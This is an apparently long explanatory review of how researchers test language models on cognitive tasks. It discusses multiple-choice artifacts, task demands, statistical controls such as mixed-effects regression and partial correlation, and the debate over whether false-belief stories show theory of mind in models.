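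In other traces, the model guessed the missing question and answered that. On ARC, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time when its answer was right, compared with 9% when its answer was wrong. Balepur and colleagues can't rule out that the models had seen the questions in training, and a trace may not show how a model reached its answer. But if the traces are roughly accurate, a correct answer from the options alone doesn't always mean the item is bad.

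The labels can also produce a pattern that looks like a psychological trait. In one of Hou and colleagues' tasks, models classified strings of letters and then bet one or two sweets on each answer, and 37 of the 54 always bet the same amount. Gemma 3 27B was right 86.7% of the time but always made the low bet, which might seem like a lack of confidence. The researchers then labelled the bets A and B and tried the labels both ways round. Of 51 models, 30 chose the same letter at least 90% of the time, so most of the constant betting seems to have come from a preference for a label.

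Chandak and colleagues recommend letting the model answer freely and having a second model compare the answer with the correct one. On hard maths problems, they measured how well scoring methods agreed with a rule-based check of the free answers, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When DeepSeek-V3 judged the answers, it scored 0.98 with the correct answer and 0.72 without it. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and comparing the probabilities of the options scored 0.07.

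In this comparison, the target capacity is writing a correct answer, so multiple choice does poorly partly because it measures something else. Free-answer tests also need questions that are clear without options. Chandak and colleagues had to drop more than half of the questions from the two general benchmarks they converted, and they did not test whether a model could fool the scorer with vague or multiple answers.

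### When is a task demand a fair excuse?

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf argue in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024) that researchers readily question whether a success shows competence but rarely question whether a failure shows its absence. They use the term auxiliary oversight for the mistake of overlooking other causes of failure. A model may fail because of a task demand, too little computation before the answer, or interference from another process in the model. In one small network trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces), memorised answers were still causing errors after a general method for adding had formed.

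Millière and Rathkopf also reject mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a model lacks a capacity if it succeeds by a different method from people. A model might learn a general procedure for addition that no person uses. They would still say that it can add, because the procedure works on new sums, whereas a table of memorised sums would not. This seems right if the claim is only that the model can add, but researchers who want to know whether it adds as people do need to examine its method.

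Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard "under ideal conditions". This definition carries a risk, because if a model's defender can decide which conditions are ideal after seeing the results, no failure will ever count against the model. They do set two limits. A demand is genuine only if it lowers performance, and auxiliary only if it is conceptually independent of the capacity being tested.

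Questions about grammar meet both conditions, at least for smaller models. Letter counting is a useful test of the first condition. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) attributes models' trouble with counting the letter *r* in "strawberry" to tokenization. If so, the trouble should largely disappear when the prompt puts spaces between the letters, so that each has its own token. If the model still miscounts, tokenization wasn't the main cause.

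The second condition is harder to apply because people disagree about what a capacity includes. For example, they still dispute whether counting is part of solving analogies in an unfamiliar alphabet.

A prompt that removes a demand must also avoid giving away the answer. If a model passes only after the prompt explains that Sally did not see the move, the prompt includes part of the reasoning that the test was meant to measure. A control task with the same demand, such as Zaitchik's photograph task, is a useful check. If long stories are the problem, the model should also fail equally long stories that involve no beliefs.

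Hu and Frank's claim could be refuted because they predicted that the gap would shrink as models grew, and on the trick problems the evidence for this was not significant. Someone who blames every failure on a new task demand, and never tests whether removing it helps, makes no prediction about what the model will do. Neither does someone who says "it would succeed with more reasoning" without specifying how much more. Critics can make the same mistake by rejecting every success that doesn't come from a method humans would use.

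### Comparing people and models fairly

People in experiments often get help that models don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists instructions, practice trials and attention checks. Millière and Rathkopf describe a case where this mattered. In an earlier study, people did better than models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but the people had received training and feedback while the models had seen no examples. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. The examples may have taught the models about the sentences as well as the task, but the people's training may have done the same.

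Text versions of human tasks can also favour models. The models that Hou and colleagues tested repeated lists of nine digits with 75% accuracy, compared with 33% for people, but the digits stayed in the models' prompt while people had to remember them. The researchers therefore do not treat the result as a measure of memory. They also did not test people on the text versions, so the change of format could explain part of any difference between people and models in their data.

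### Hidden probabilities and reasoning traces

Many of these comparisons are possible only with open models. In 2023, OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary tokens for one of its models. Song and colleagues left commercial models out of their study because most of them don't provide the necessary numbers.

When a closed model doesn't report its probabilities, researchers can estimate some of them by repeated sampling. If a model answers "basket" in 60 of 100 runs, its true rate is probably between 50% and 70%. But the probability of a whole sentence may be less than one in a billion, and no practical number of runs would show which of two such sentences is more likely. So if a closed model fails a question about grammar, outside researchers can't check its sentence probabilities as Hu and Levy did.

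Reasoning traces make even visible probabilities harder to use. The probability of an answer is now an average over all the traces the model might write:

P(basket) = Σₜ P(t) · P(basket | t)

Here *t* is a trace. Suppose 70% of traces lead to a 0.99 probability of "basket" and the other 30% to a 0.99 probability of "box". After any single trace, the model looks almost certain, but over many runs it answers "basket" only about 70% of the time.

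Reading the probabilities before the trace begins avoids the averaging, but it tests the model without its reasoning. Chandak and colleagues suggest that this may be why comparing the probabilities of options agreed poorly with the free answers. In another of Hou and colleagues' tasks, models had to say whether each letter matched the one two places earlier. Of the 32 models that could tell matches from non-matches better than chance, only three reached 80% accuracy, averaged over matches and non-matches. Those three, with just 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, were the only models in the study that wrote a reasoning trace before answering.

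## How is the sought signal separated from everything else in the answers?

Suppose a researcher has scored a model's answers to every prompt in a family. The scores vary partly because of what Sally saw and partly because of other things, such as which container the story mentions first, whether the question uses the word "thinks", and whether the model tends to answer that balls are in baskets regardless of the story. Statistical methods can separate these influences, but only if the researcher has thought of them and measured them well.

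### Subtracting a control condition

The simplest method is subtraction. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, told models that their earlier answer was wrong and counted how often they gave a different one. Models change some of their answers whenever the prompt changes, so Ackerman also ran a control with the neutral message "Your response was lost in transmission." If a model changes 45% of its answers after the first message and 30% after the neutral one, only the 15-point difference is evidence that being told of a mistake had any effect.

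Subtracting one condition's results from the other's cancels whatever is the same in both. If the conditions differ in anything besides the target capacity, the result includes that difference too.

### Twelve scenarios in sixteen versions

*Do Large Language Models know what humans know?* (Trott, Jones and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 and people on a new set of false-belief passages that makes subtraction fairly safe. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) later tested 41 open-weight models from five families on the same passages.

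In one of the 12 scenarios, David stores some wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends partway through a sentence, and the model's probabilities for "garage" and "fridge" show where it expects David to look. Each scenario has 16 versions, which combine four features with two values each:

| Feature | Values |
|---|---|
| Knowledge state | David is away during the move, or he watches it |
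| Knowledge cue | "David thinks the wine is in the", or "David goes to get the wine from the" |
| First mention | The passage mentions the start location first, or the end location |
| Recent mention | The passage mentions the start location last, or the end location |

That gives 192 passages, each mentioning both locations twice. For every passage, the researchers calculated the log odds of the start location over the end location. The value is positive if the model assigns more probability to the garage, which is right if David was away, and negative if it assigns more to the fridge, which is right if he watched.

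All the combinations appear equally often, so the other three features cancel when a researcher subtracts the average for one knowledge state from the average for the other. A regression does the same job and also estimates what each of the other features contributes:

log odds = b₀ + b₁·Knowledge + b₂·Cue + b₃·First + b₄·Recent + error

If Knowledge is 1 when the character watches the move and 0 otherwise, b₁ is the change in log odds from watching, with the other three features held constant. b₁ should be negative. Regression is more useful when a design is unbalanced. If most of the false-belief passages mentioned the start location first, subtraction would mix the effects of belief and mention order, but regression could still separate them, provided the two features didn't always occur together.

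The additional terms capture real effects. GPT-3's log odds were 1.32 higher when the passage mentioned the start location first, although the order of mention has nothing to do with belief. The model also tended to favor the start location after "thinks" and the end location after "goes to get".

The choice of outcome affects what a regression can find. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 models on these passages and used correctness as the outcome instead of log odds. They found that "thinks" raised accuracy when the character had missed the move and lowered it when the character had seen it. This pattern would arise if "thinks" shifted answers towards the start location in general, because that location is correct only when the character missed the move. Such a shift appears as a single effect of the cue when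 the outcome is log odds, but when the outcome is correctness it appears as an interaction between the cue and whether the character saw the move. A regression on correctness without an interaction term could therefore miss it almost entirely.

### Why 192 passages are not 192 independent tests

The 16 versions of the wine story all contain a garage and a fridge. If a model strongly associates wine with fridges, its log odds will be too low in all 16. An ordinary regression would treat these as 16 separate pieces of evidence.

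A mixed-effects model is a regression that allows for such groups. For scenario *i*, it replaces the single baseline b₀ with b₀ + uᵢ, and the single effect b₁ with b₁ + vᵢ. The term uᵢ, called a random intercept, gives each scenario its own baseline. The term vᵢ, called a random slope, lets the effect of knowledge differ between scenarios, since a language model may keep track of who saw what in the wine story but not in one about a book. The regression treats the 12 scenarios as a sample of all those the researchers could have written, and estimates how much uᵢ and vᵢ vary between scenarios.

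A regression may report a standard error that is much too small if it lacks random slopes, which let the effect of knowledge vary between scenarios. Suppose that effect varies with a standard deviation of 1.5. With 12 scenarios, the standard error of the average effect can't fall below 1.5/√12, or about 0.43, no matter how many versions of each scenario the researchers add. With 48 scenarios, the limit is about 0.22.

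Psychologists have known about the problem since Herbert Clark described the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy" in 1973, but it is still common in language-model research. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) avoids it by using mixed-effects models to re-analyse a well-known study of reworded arithmetic. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, reports that standard errors can more than triple once the analysis treats repeated answers to the same item as related.

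### Testing 41 models

To decide whether a model was sensitive to knowledge state, Trott and colleagues used a likelihood-ratio test. They fitted the mixed-effects model twice, with and without the term for knowledge state, and compared how well the two versions fitted. The test statistic is

Λ = 2 × (log L with the term − log L without it)

where L is the likelihood, a measure of how probable the fitted regression makes the observed data. The version with the extra term always fits at least as well, so the question is whether it fits better than chance would explain. If knowledge state has no effect, Λ exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

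The researchers ran this test on 41 models, so about two would pass at the 5% level by luck even if none were sensitive. They therefore applied the Holm-Bonferroni correction, which sorts the results from strongest to weakest and requires the strongest to have a *p*-value below 0.05/41, the next below 0.05/40, and so on until one fails. Fourteen models passed, all with effects in the right direction and Λ between 11.9 and 21.4. Even at 11.9, including knowledge state makes the likelihood about 380 times as high.

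Sensitivity is different from accuracy. A model whose log odds for the garage are 3 when David is away and 1 when he watches is sensitive to what he saw, but it favours the garage both times and scores 50%. The 41 models averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best reached 74.5%, about the same as GPT-3. People scored 82.7%. The researchers also tested seven larger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. All seven were sensitive to knowledge state, but their accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 73.4%. They did not test leading commercial models, so these results don't show how well the best current systems would do.

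The human score depends heavily on which participants are included. Trott and colleagues recruited 1,156 people online in the GPT-3 study and kept 613 of them. Most of the others had given a wrong answer when asked where the object really was at the start or end of the story. Among everyone who named one of the two locations, accuracy was 73.1%, slightly below GPT-3's. The exclusions were reasonable, because the researchers had planned them in advance and three-quarters of the wrong answers to the checks named neither location, which suggests that those people weren't paying attention. Still, the claim that people outperform the models applies to people who read the story carefully, not to everyone recruited.

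### What the models leave unexplained in people

Trott and colleagues also tried to predict people's answers. Each of 613 people had read one passage and completed its last sentence. The researchers used the knowledge cue, the order of mention and a language model's log odds for the same passage to predict whether a person would name the start location. They then added knowledge state to see whether the prediction improved.

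Adding knowledge state to a regression that already included a model's log odds and the other features improved the prediction of people's answers for all 41 models, with Λ between 123.6 and 195.4. If the log odds captured the whole effect of knowledge state on those answers, adding it should have made no difference beyond chance. The part of the answers still related to knowledge state after these controls is a residual signal.

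These values may be inflated. The GPT-3 study ran nearly the same test on the same human answers and got a Λ of only 30.4. Its regression included random slopes for knowledge state, while the later study's had only random intercepts, which probably explains much of the gap. *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a 2026 analysis of how well models grade short written answers, warns that regressions with only random intercepts can lead to overly optimistic conclusions. A value of 30.4 is still far above the threshold, so the finding holds even with random slopes.

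Trott and colleagues use language models as a stand-in for what a learner could pick up from text alone. On that view, the residual suggests that people also rely on something else, such as social experience or an innate ability. It doesn't show that the models are insensitive to belief, since 14 of them passed the test for sensitivity. A residual of zero wouldn't show that a model reasons about beliefs, because a model that had learned to imitate people's answers would also leave no residual.

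A more direct comparison supports their reading. Knowledge state changed people's answers more than it changed those of any of the 41 models. But the effect of "thinks" on people was at the 49th percentile of its effects on the models. If the models were generally less responsive than people, both effects should have been smaller in the models.

### Partial correlation

Trott and colleagues could control the order in which a story mentioned the locations because they wrote the stories. Researchers can't always control a confound this way. Ackerman's Delegate Game, for example, tests whether a model can tell which questions it will get right by letting the model either answer a question or pass it to a teammate. A model that mostly keeps the questions it got right earlier may have some sense of its own knowledge, or it may just be giving the teammate questions that look hard to anyone.

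Partial correlation is a way to separate these explanations. It removes from each of two variables the part that a third can predict, then correlates what is left. Let *x* be whether the model got the question right earlier, *y* whether it decides to answer, and *z* the question's surface difficulty, scored so that easier-looking questions have higher values. Then

r(xy·z) = [r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)] / √[(1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²)]

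Suppose earlier correctness correlates 0.40 with the decision to answer, and surface difficulty correlates 0.60 with earlier correctness and 0.50 with the decision. Surface difficulty alone would produce a correlation of 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.30 between the other two. The calculation is

(0.40 − 0.30) / √(0.64 × 0.75) = 0.10 / 0.69 ≈ 0.14

Most of the original correlation of 0.40, which seemed to be reasonable evidence of self-knowledge, came from how hard the questions looked. Based on the squared correlations, earlier correctness accounts for 16% of the variance in the decisions before the correction, but only about 2% of the remaining variance after it.

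A regression that includes surface difficulty would test the same thing as a partial correlation, but a partial correlation always falls between −1 and 1, which makes it easier to compare across studies. Researchers can use the same formula to remove the effect of model size when they compare two probes across many models. Both methods remove only a straight-line relationship unless the researcher adds other terms. If a model declines medium-length questions but answers short and long ones, a straight line for length will not capture this pattern.

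### A noisy control removes too little

The formula assumes that the researcher has measured surface difficulty accurately. In practice, the measure might be one person's rating or a rough indicator such as question length.

Suppose earlier correctness and the decision to answer correlate 0.30 instead of 0.40, with the other true correlations unchanged. Surface difficulty now explains the whole relationship, and the true residual is (0.30 − 0.30) / 0.69 = 0. But suppose also that the measure of difficulty has a reliability of 0.5, meaning that half of its variance reflects real differences in difficulty and the other half is random error. Random error shrinks each correlation with difficulty by the square root of the reliability, about 0.71. The researcher therefore observes 0.42 instead of 0.60, and 0.35 instead of 0.50. Their product is 0.15, so the computed residual is

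(0.30 − 0.15) / √(0.82 × 0.875) = 0.15 / 0.85 ≈ 0.18

The model has no self-knowledge beyond surface difficulty, but the analysis wrongly shows some. The false residual is 0.18, larger than the real residual of 0.14 in the earlier example.

More data makes this worse, because it gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. With 50 questions, a residual of 0.18 is about 1.2 standard errors from zero, and the researcher would probably dismiss it, but with 500 it is about 4 standard errors from zero, which would normally count as very strong evidence.

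Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, showed that a false correlation can persist after controlling for an unreliable measure of a confounder. They simulated 120 summer days on which hot weather increased both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced this to −0.02, as it should. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.40, reduced it only to 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, 92% produced a false link between ice cream and drowning.

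They also calculated error rates for other kinds of study. In one with 30,000 people, correlations of 0.2 and a reliability of 0.4, researchers would wrongly conclude 76% of the time that a variable matters, instead of the intended 5%. Even at a reliability of 0.8, which psychologists usually consider acceptable, the error rate was 25%.

Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which account for measurement error explicitly. Researchers with several measures of difficulty can estimate reliability from how well the measures agree. Those with only one can assume a range of reliabilities and see when the conclusion changes. If we treat 0.60 and 0.50 as the observed correlations, the earlier residual of 0.14 would fall to 0.10 at a reliability of 0.9, to 0.04 at 0.8, and to zero at 0.75. A researcher who wants to claim that the model has self-knowledge therefore needs a good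 reason to think the reliability is above 0.75.

It would be hard to give one if the measure were question length. A program can count characters without error, but length is only loosely related to how hard a question looks. For this calculation, the part of length unrelated to difficulty acts like random error.

The same problem affects the test on people's answers, which uses a language model's log odds to control for everything a learner could get from text. This control is noisy, and even the best model's log odds explained only 26% of the variation between passages in how people answered. Even if people learned everything they know about beliefs from language, a noisy control would probably leave some effect of knowledge state unexplained. The direct comparison of effect sizes is therefore better evidence than the large values of Λ.

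### Confounds that nobody measured

A regression can't account for a variable it leaves out. In the example passages, the character leaves the room in both versions, so leaving doesn't by itself reveal the answer. But the version in which he knows about the move uses "watches", and the version in which he doesn't uses "While he is away". These phrases vary with the knowledge state, as "window" and "asleep" did in the four Sally stories, so the regression can't separate the effect of the wording from that of the knowledge state.

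As a further control, Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, asked the same question about the character who moved the object. Marta moved the wine herself, so the right answer is the fridge whatever David saw. But the answers of OLMo 2 13B, the most accurate of the 41 models, still shifted with what David knew. So at least some of its sensitivity to knowledge state isn't tied to the right person. The original regression couldn't have revealed this, because every question was about the same character.

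When no such control is available, researchers can estimate how strong a hidden confound would have to be to overturn the result. *The Language of Approval*, a 2025 study of which features of Reddit posts attract positive feedback, added simulated confounds of increasing strength until the effects stopped being significant. For most of the effects it checked, a hidden confound would have to explain more than 13% of the variance. This is only limited reassurance, because the strongest confound the study measured explained 12%.

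### Too few scenarios and too few models

Random slopes protect against false positives, but researchers need enough scenarios to estimate them. With only 12, the software may fail to converge, meaning that it can't settle on an estimate. Bates, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) showed in *Parsimonious Mixed Models* that this usually happens because the regression is too complex for the data, and that a regression can be too complex even when the software does produce an answer. Dropping the slopes can fix the convergence problem, but it brings back the risk of false positives. Długosz and colleagues instead re-ran their analysis on thousands of random samples of whole question templates, which keeps related questions together. Writing more scenarios is slower but better, because it adds information that no analysis can extract from 12.

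A study can also test too few models, or models that are too alike. When Trott and colleagues analysed all 41 models together, log odds were 1.5 lower on average when the character saw the move, with a standard error of 0.37. Many of the 41 are versions of the same model, before and after training to follow instructions, and models from the same family tended to give similar answers. The uncertainty about models in general is therefore larger than 0.37. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than five independent models as descriptive only, and the 41 models come from five families, which barely meets that standard.

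### A non-significant effect is not an absent one

The other 27 models did not pass the test for sensitivity, but some of them may still be sensitive to what characters know. Suppose one had an estimated effect of −0.4 with a standard error of 0.3. Its 95% confidence interval would run from about −1.0 to 0.2, which includes both zero and an effect two-thirds the size of the average across all the models. The correction for multiple tests makes it more likely that real effects are missed, because it sets a stricter standard for every model to avoid false positives.

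To show that two models differ, a researcher has to test the difference between their effects. One model passing and the other failing is not enough, because their effects might be almost equal, with one just above the threshold and one just below.

Evidence that an effect is absent requires an equivalence test. Before seeing the data, the researcher chooses a range of effects too small to matter in practice, such as −0.5 to 0.5. At the usual 5% level, the test supports absence if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that range. An estimate of −0.1 with a standard error of 0.1 would pass, because its interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.06. The estimate of −0.4 would not, so the result for that model would be inconclusive. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses equivalence tests with bounds fixed in advance, and also compares two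 samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists.

It is plausible that some of the 27 models lack any sensitivity to what the character saw. Rivière and colleagues found that the Pythia models they tested, which were trained on far less text than the OLMo 2 models, stayed at chance accuracy regardless of size. But a model can score 50% while its log odds still shift with what the character saw, so chance accuracy doesn't prove that the sensitivity is absent.

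## Do false-belief stories test reasoning about other minds?

In February 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 answered questions about false-belief stories roughly as well as nine-year-old children. He argued that either the stories are a valid test of theory of mind and the model has it, or the model lacks it and psychologists need to rethink tests they have used on children for decades. He accepted the first option. Critics first responded by changing the stories, and the debate has since turned to what happens inside a model when it answers.

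### Forty new tasks

Kosinski used two kinds of story. In the Sally-Anne kind, an object moves while a character is away. In the other, which psychologists call the unexpected-contents task, a character finds a container that doesn't hold what it appears to hold. For example, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She can't see inside, but she reads the label, so she should believe the bag holds chocolate.

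According to Keller and Eisenmann, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks to keep models from answering from memory. But in the first version of the study, every character's belief was false, so a model could pass by always naming the place the object had been moved from. Shapira, Levy and colleagues pointed out this weakness in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023).

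The version Kosinski published in 2024 closed this gap. Each task had a false-belief story, three closely matched stories in which the character's belief was true, and reversed versions of all four. A model had to get all eight right to solve the task. Flipping a coin for each story would solve at most one task in 256. GPT-4 solved three-quarters of the tasks, about as many as children solve at the age of six. If its errors were independent, it would have gotten about 96.5% of the individual stories right. GPT-3.5, the model earlier compared with nine-year-olds, solved only 20% under the stricter rule.

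Those scores are out of date. Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, what a character believed was in a container after someone had switched its contents while the character was away. The models answered correctly 99.7% of the time on average without writing a reasoning trace. Newer models have come out since, and they probably do at least as well.

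Even the 99.7% score has the same weakness as the results from Kosinski's first version, because Ackerman scored this question only on stories in which the belief was false. A model that always named the first object put into the container could do just as well. A second question asked whether the character knew for certain what the container held. The same models averaged 95.0% on it, which is better evidence that they keep track of what each character saw, because this question covered both kinds of story.

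### Ullman's eight changes

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed two of Kosinski's stories in four ways each. One was the popcorn story. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, Mark moves the cat to a box, and John comes back. The changes should make the standard answer wrong, usually because the character now has a way to know the truth. Ullman then measured the probabilities GPT-3.5 gave to completions of two sentences, one about what the character believes and one about what they love eating or where they will look.

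| Story | Standard answer after "believes" or "thinks" | Standard answer after "loves eating" or "will look" |
|---|---|---|
| **Popcorn, original** | 99% | 82% |
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is inside | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label | 87% | 63% |
| **Cat, original** | 98% | 98% |
| The containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
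| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John about the move | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

The standard answer is right in the two original stories and wrong in the other eight. GPT-3.5 still rated it more likely in 15 of the 16 altered cases. The exception was the transparent-bag story, where the model assigned a 58% probability to "popcorn" after "She loves eating". Ullman first reported a failure there too, but traced it to an accidental double space in the prompt, which had made "chocolate" more likely.

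Ullman argued that failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers 100 small multiplication problems correctly and then fails completely on 213 × 261, nobody should report a success rate of 99%, because the failure suggests that it had memorised the small ones. He also rejected Kosinski's dilemma, arguing that we can reasonably trust a test with children and distrust it with a machine because we have different expectations about how each arrives at its answers.

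The multiplication argument works only if the failed item tests the same capacity as the rest. 213 × 261 clearly does, but the transparent-bag story tests whether the model can infer what transparency implies as well as whether it can reason about beliefs. Some of Ullman's stories are also less clear than they look. In one, Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, yet the story ends with the statement that John "doesn't know what happened in the room when he was away", which could make a careful reader hesitate.

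### A larger stress test

Ullman's test of eight altered stories on one model is enough to show that a success is fragile, but not how often such changes cause errors. Shapira and colleagues extended Ullman's changes to the rest of Kosinski's early stories, for a total of 183 questions, and tested a series of OpenAI models. On the moved-object stories, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the originals and 83.3% when someone told the character about the move. It scored 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the containers instead of in them.

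An older model in the same series did better on several of the changes. It scored 66.7% with transparent containers, 71.4% with objects on top, and 93.8% when the question was about the character who had moved the object, compared with GPT-4's 68.8% on that last type. If the newer models had become better at reasoning about beliefs, they should have improved on both the original and the altered stories. A stronger tendency to give the standard answer would instead raise scores where that answer is right and lower them where it is wrong, which matches the results. The set had only 73 questions about moved objects, though, so the percentages for each type of change are rough.

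Shapira and colleagues suggested two sources for such a habit. People rarely write down the obvious, so training text contains few stories in which a character sees an object and then correctly believes it is there. Developers also train models to be cooperative, which may lead them to treat every detail in a prompt as relevant, including a label mentioned in the story.

Some researchers concluded that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task lacks theory of mind in general. A comparison with people soon showed that this standard is too strict.

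### People fail some of the changes too

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave five kinds of test to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, in 15 separate sessions each, and collected answers from 1,907 people across the project. Both people and models scored close to 100% on ordinary false-belief stories, including new stories that kept the logic of the published ones. Exposure to the exact items in training therefore can't explain the models' scores, although the plot was still familiar.

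In a control study, 757 people were given altered stories like Ullman's. The GPT models did poorly, as expected, but people also failed on half of the alterations. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, note that the models still did significantly worse than people. The alterations therefore reveal a difference between models and people, but they aren't trivial, and researchers shouldn't assume that a person would get them all right.

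Part of the difficulty may come from turning a scene into text. A child watching a puppet show chooses what to look at, while a reader expects each sentence in a story to be there for a reason. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a story about a transparent bag adds that Sam "cannot smell what is in the bag". This would be too obvious to mention on stage, but in writing it suggests that Sam has no other way to learn the contents and will have to rely on the label.

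Models also failed partly because, as described earlier, they often did not infer that someone who sees a transparent container knows what is in it until the prompt spelled this out. Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) found this in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* by changing the story in small steps, each designed to test one explanation of the failure. The added explanation may also have supplied part of the reasoning about belief, because "Sam recognises the contents" is only a short inference away from "Sam believes there is popcorn in the bag".

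Strachan and colleagues found a clearer case of a failure that did not reflect a missing capacity. In one story from their faux pas test, Lisa calls her friend's curtains horrible, not knowing they are new. When asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually replied that the story didn't give enough information. Of 349 answers from the two GPT models, only two stated that the character did know. When the researchers asked instead whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 answered correctly every time. GPT-4 had drawn the inference, but its answers to the original question were too cautious to state it.

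LLaMA2-70B had the opposite problem. It outscored people on the original faux pas test, with 100% in all but one session. But the correct answer to the key question was always that the character did not know, and follow-up tests suggested that LLaMA2 tended to attribute ignorance whatever the story contained. The original test alone would therefore have ranked LLaMA2 above the model that could make the inference.

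### Matching people's answers or matching how they reach them

Hu and colleagues argue that the two sides have partly been answering different questions. When a person infers a mental state, M, from someone's actions, A, the inference is a mapping, M = f(A). A model given a description of those actions produces M′ = f′(A). Researchers can ask whether M′ matches M, which compares the answers, or whether f′ matches f, which compares the computations behind them.

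They separate three claims that people make with the words "the model has theory of mind":

1. The model gives the same answers as people.
2. The model reaches those answers by the same computation as people.
3. That computation is a theory in a literal sense, a model of how mental states cause actions that the reasoner runs backwards to infer the mental states.

Each claim includes the one before it. Psychologists disagree about whether the third is true even of people, who might instead imagine what they would do in the other person's place, or link visible features of behaviour directly to mental states. Most of the positive evidence supports the first claim, while most of the negative evidence, including Ullman's changes to the stories, is meant to refute the second.

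Hu and colleagues use the mirror test to show that a test can support the first claim without the second. In this test, an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection, and if it touches its own forehead, it seems to recognise itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but that wouldn't tell us whether the test works for chimpanzees. Kosinski's dilemma leaves out the similar possibility that a false-belief test works for humans but not for language models.

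Hu and colleagues think research should focus on the computation. They recommend studying open models whose weights don't change, because developers of closed models may "train away" published failures. A developer could get a model to pass Ullman's stories by adding them to its training data, much as someone could improve a lookup table for multiplication by adding the products it got wrong. Ullman's stories have been public since February 2023, so a recent closed model's success on them is weak evidence that it would pass new stories.

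The second claim is stronger than it needs to be for many purposes. A model might track beliefs in its own way, just as it might add by a method no person uses.

### From telling to acting

Ackerman tried to move further from familiar stories by having models act on beliefs instead of describing them. The model plays a text game as player A, with B as its teammate and C and D as opponents. Players enter and leave a room and move objects between containers. Those in the room know about everything that happens there, while those outside learn only who comes and goes. At the end, the model learns which player will be asked to name the contents of a container. A right answer earns that player's team one point. Before the answer, the model can ask someone about a container or tell someone what is in it, either for a half-point penalty, or pass without a penalty.

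In one scenario, B watches an apple go into the bag and leaves. D moves the apple to the box and puts a ball in the bag. B will have to name what is in the bag, so the model should pay half a point to tell B about the ball. There are 26 scenario types in four conditions:

| Condition | When the model should pass | When it should act |
|---|---|---|
| Self knowledge | It will answer, and it saw the final contents | It will answer, but it left while others stayed: ask B |
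| Teammate knowledge | B will answer and saw the final contents | B will answer, but the contents changed after B left: tell B |
| True or false belief | B is outside but still has the right belief | B is outside and has the wrong belief: tell B |
| Teammate or opponent | An opponent will answer, or only an opponent has the information | B needs information or can provide it: tell or ask B |

Ackerman also counted a lie as a success in some cases where an opponent had to answer. He balanced the scoring so that always choosing one of the two plausible actions in a condition would score 50%. He ran every scenario ten times on each of 28 models, all released since May 2024, using different objects and containers each time. A search of four open training datasets found few or no copies of the game's distinctive phrases, although closed datasets could still contain similar plots.

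Ten people also played, and did well in all four conditions. Ackerman recruited them through online groups for people interested in AI alignment and suspected that they were more intelligent and attentive than average. He avoided detailed comparisons with models and used the human results to check that the game was clear and playable. Ten people are enough for that check, but their results can't establish a precise human level of performance.

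The results depended heavily on whether a model could write a reasoning trace. With a trace, the best models were nearly perfect in all four conditions. Without one, Ackerman reports, models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance in any condition, while some newer ones matched people in the three conditions that involved other players. The claim about older models is too broad, because in a follow-up on seven of the more successful models, GPT-4o scored 90.0% on teammate knowledge without a trace. None of the models did notably better than chance on self knowledge without a trace.

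The same follow-up found a gap between answering questions about beliefs and acting on them. Without a reasoning trace, Claude Opus 4.6 identified the teammate's false belief correctly every time, but scored only 60.0% in the condition that required acting on whether the belief was true or false. Of the seven models, only GPT-5.2 did well in that condition, at 98.3%. The most common mistake was giving the teammate unnecessary information. For example, when teammate B had watched an orange go into the bag and nobody had touched it since, Opus 4.6 spent half a point to tell B about the orange. With a reasoning trace, it inferred that B already knew, and passed.

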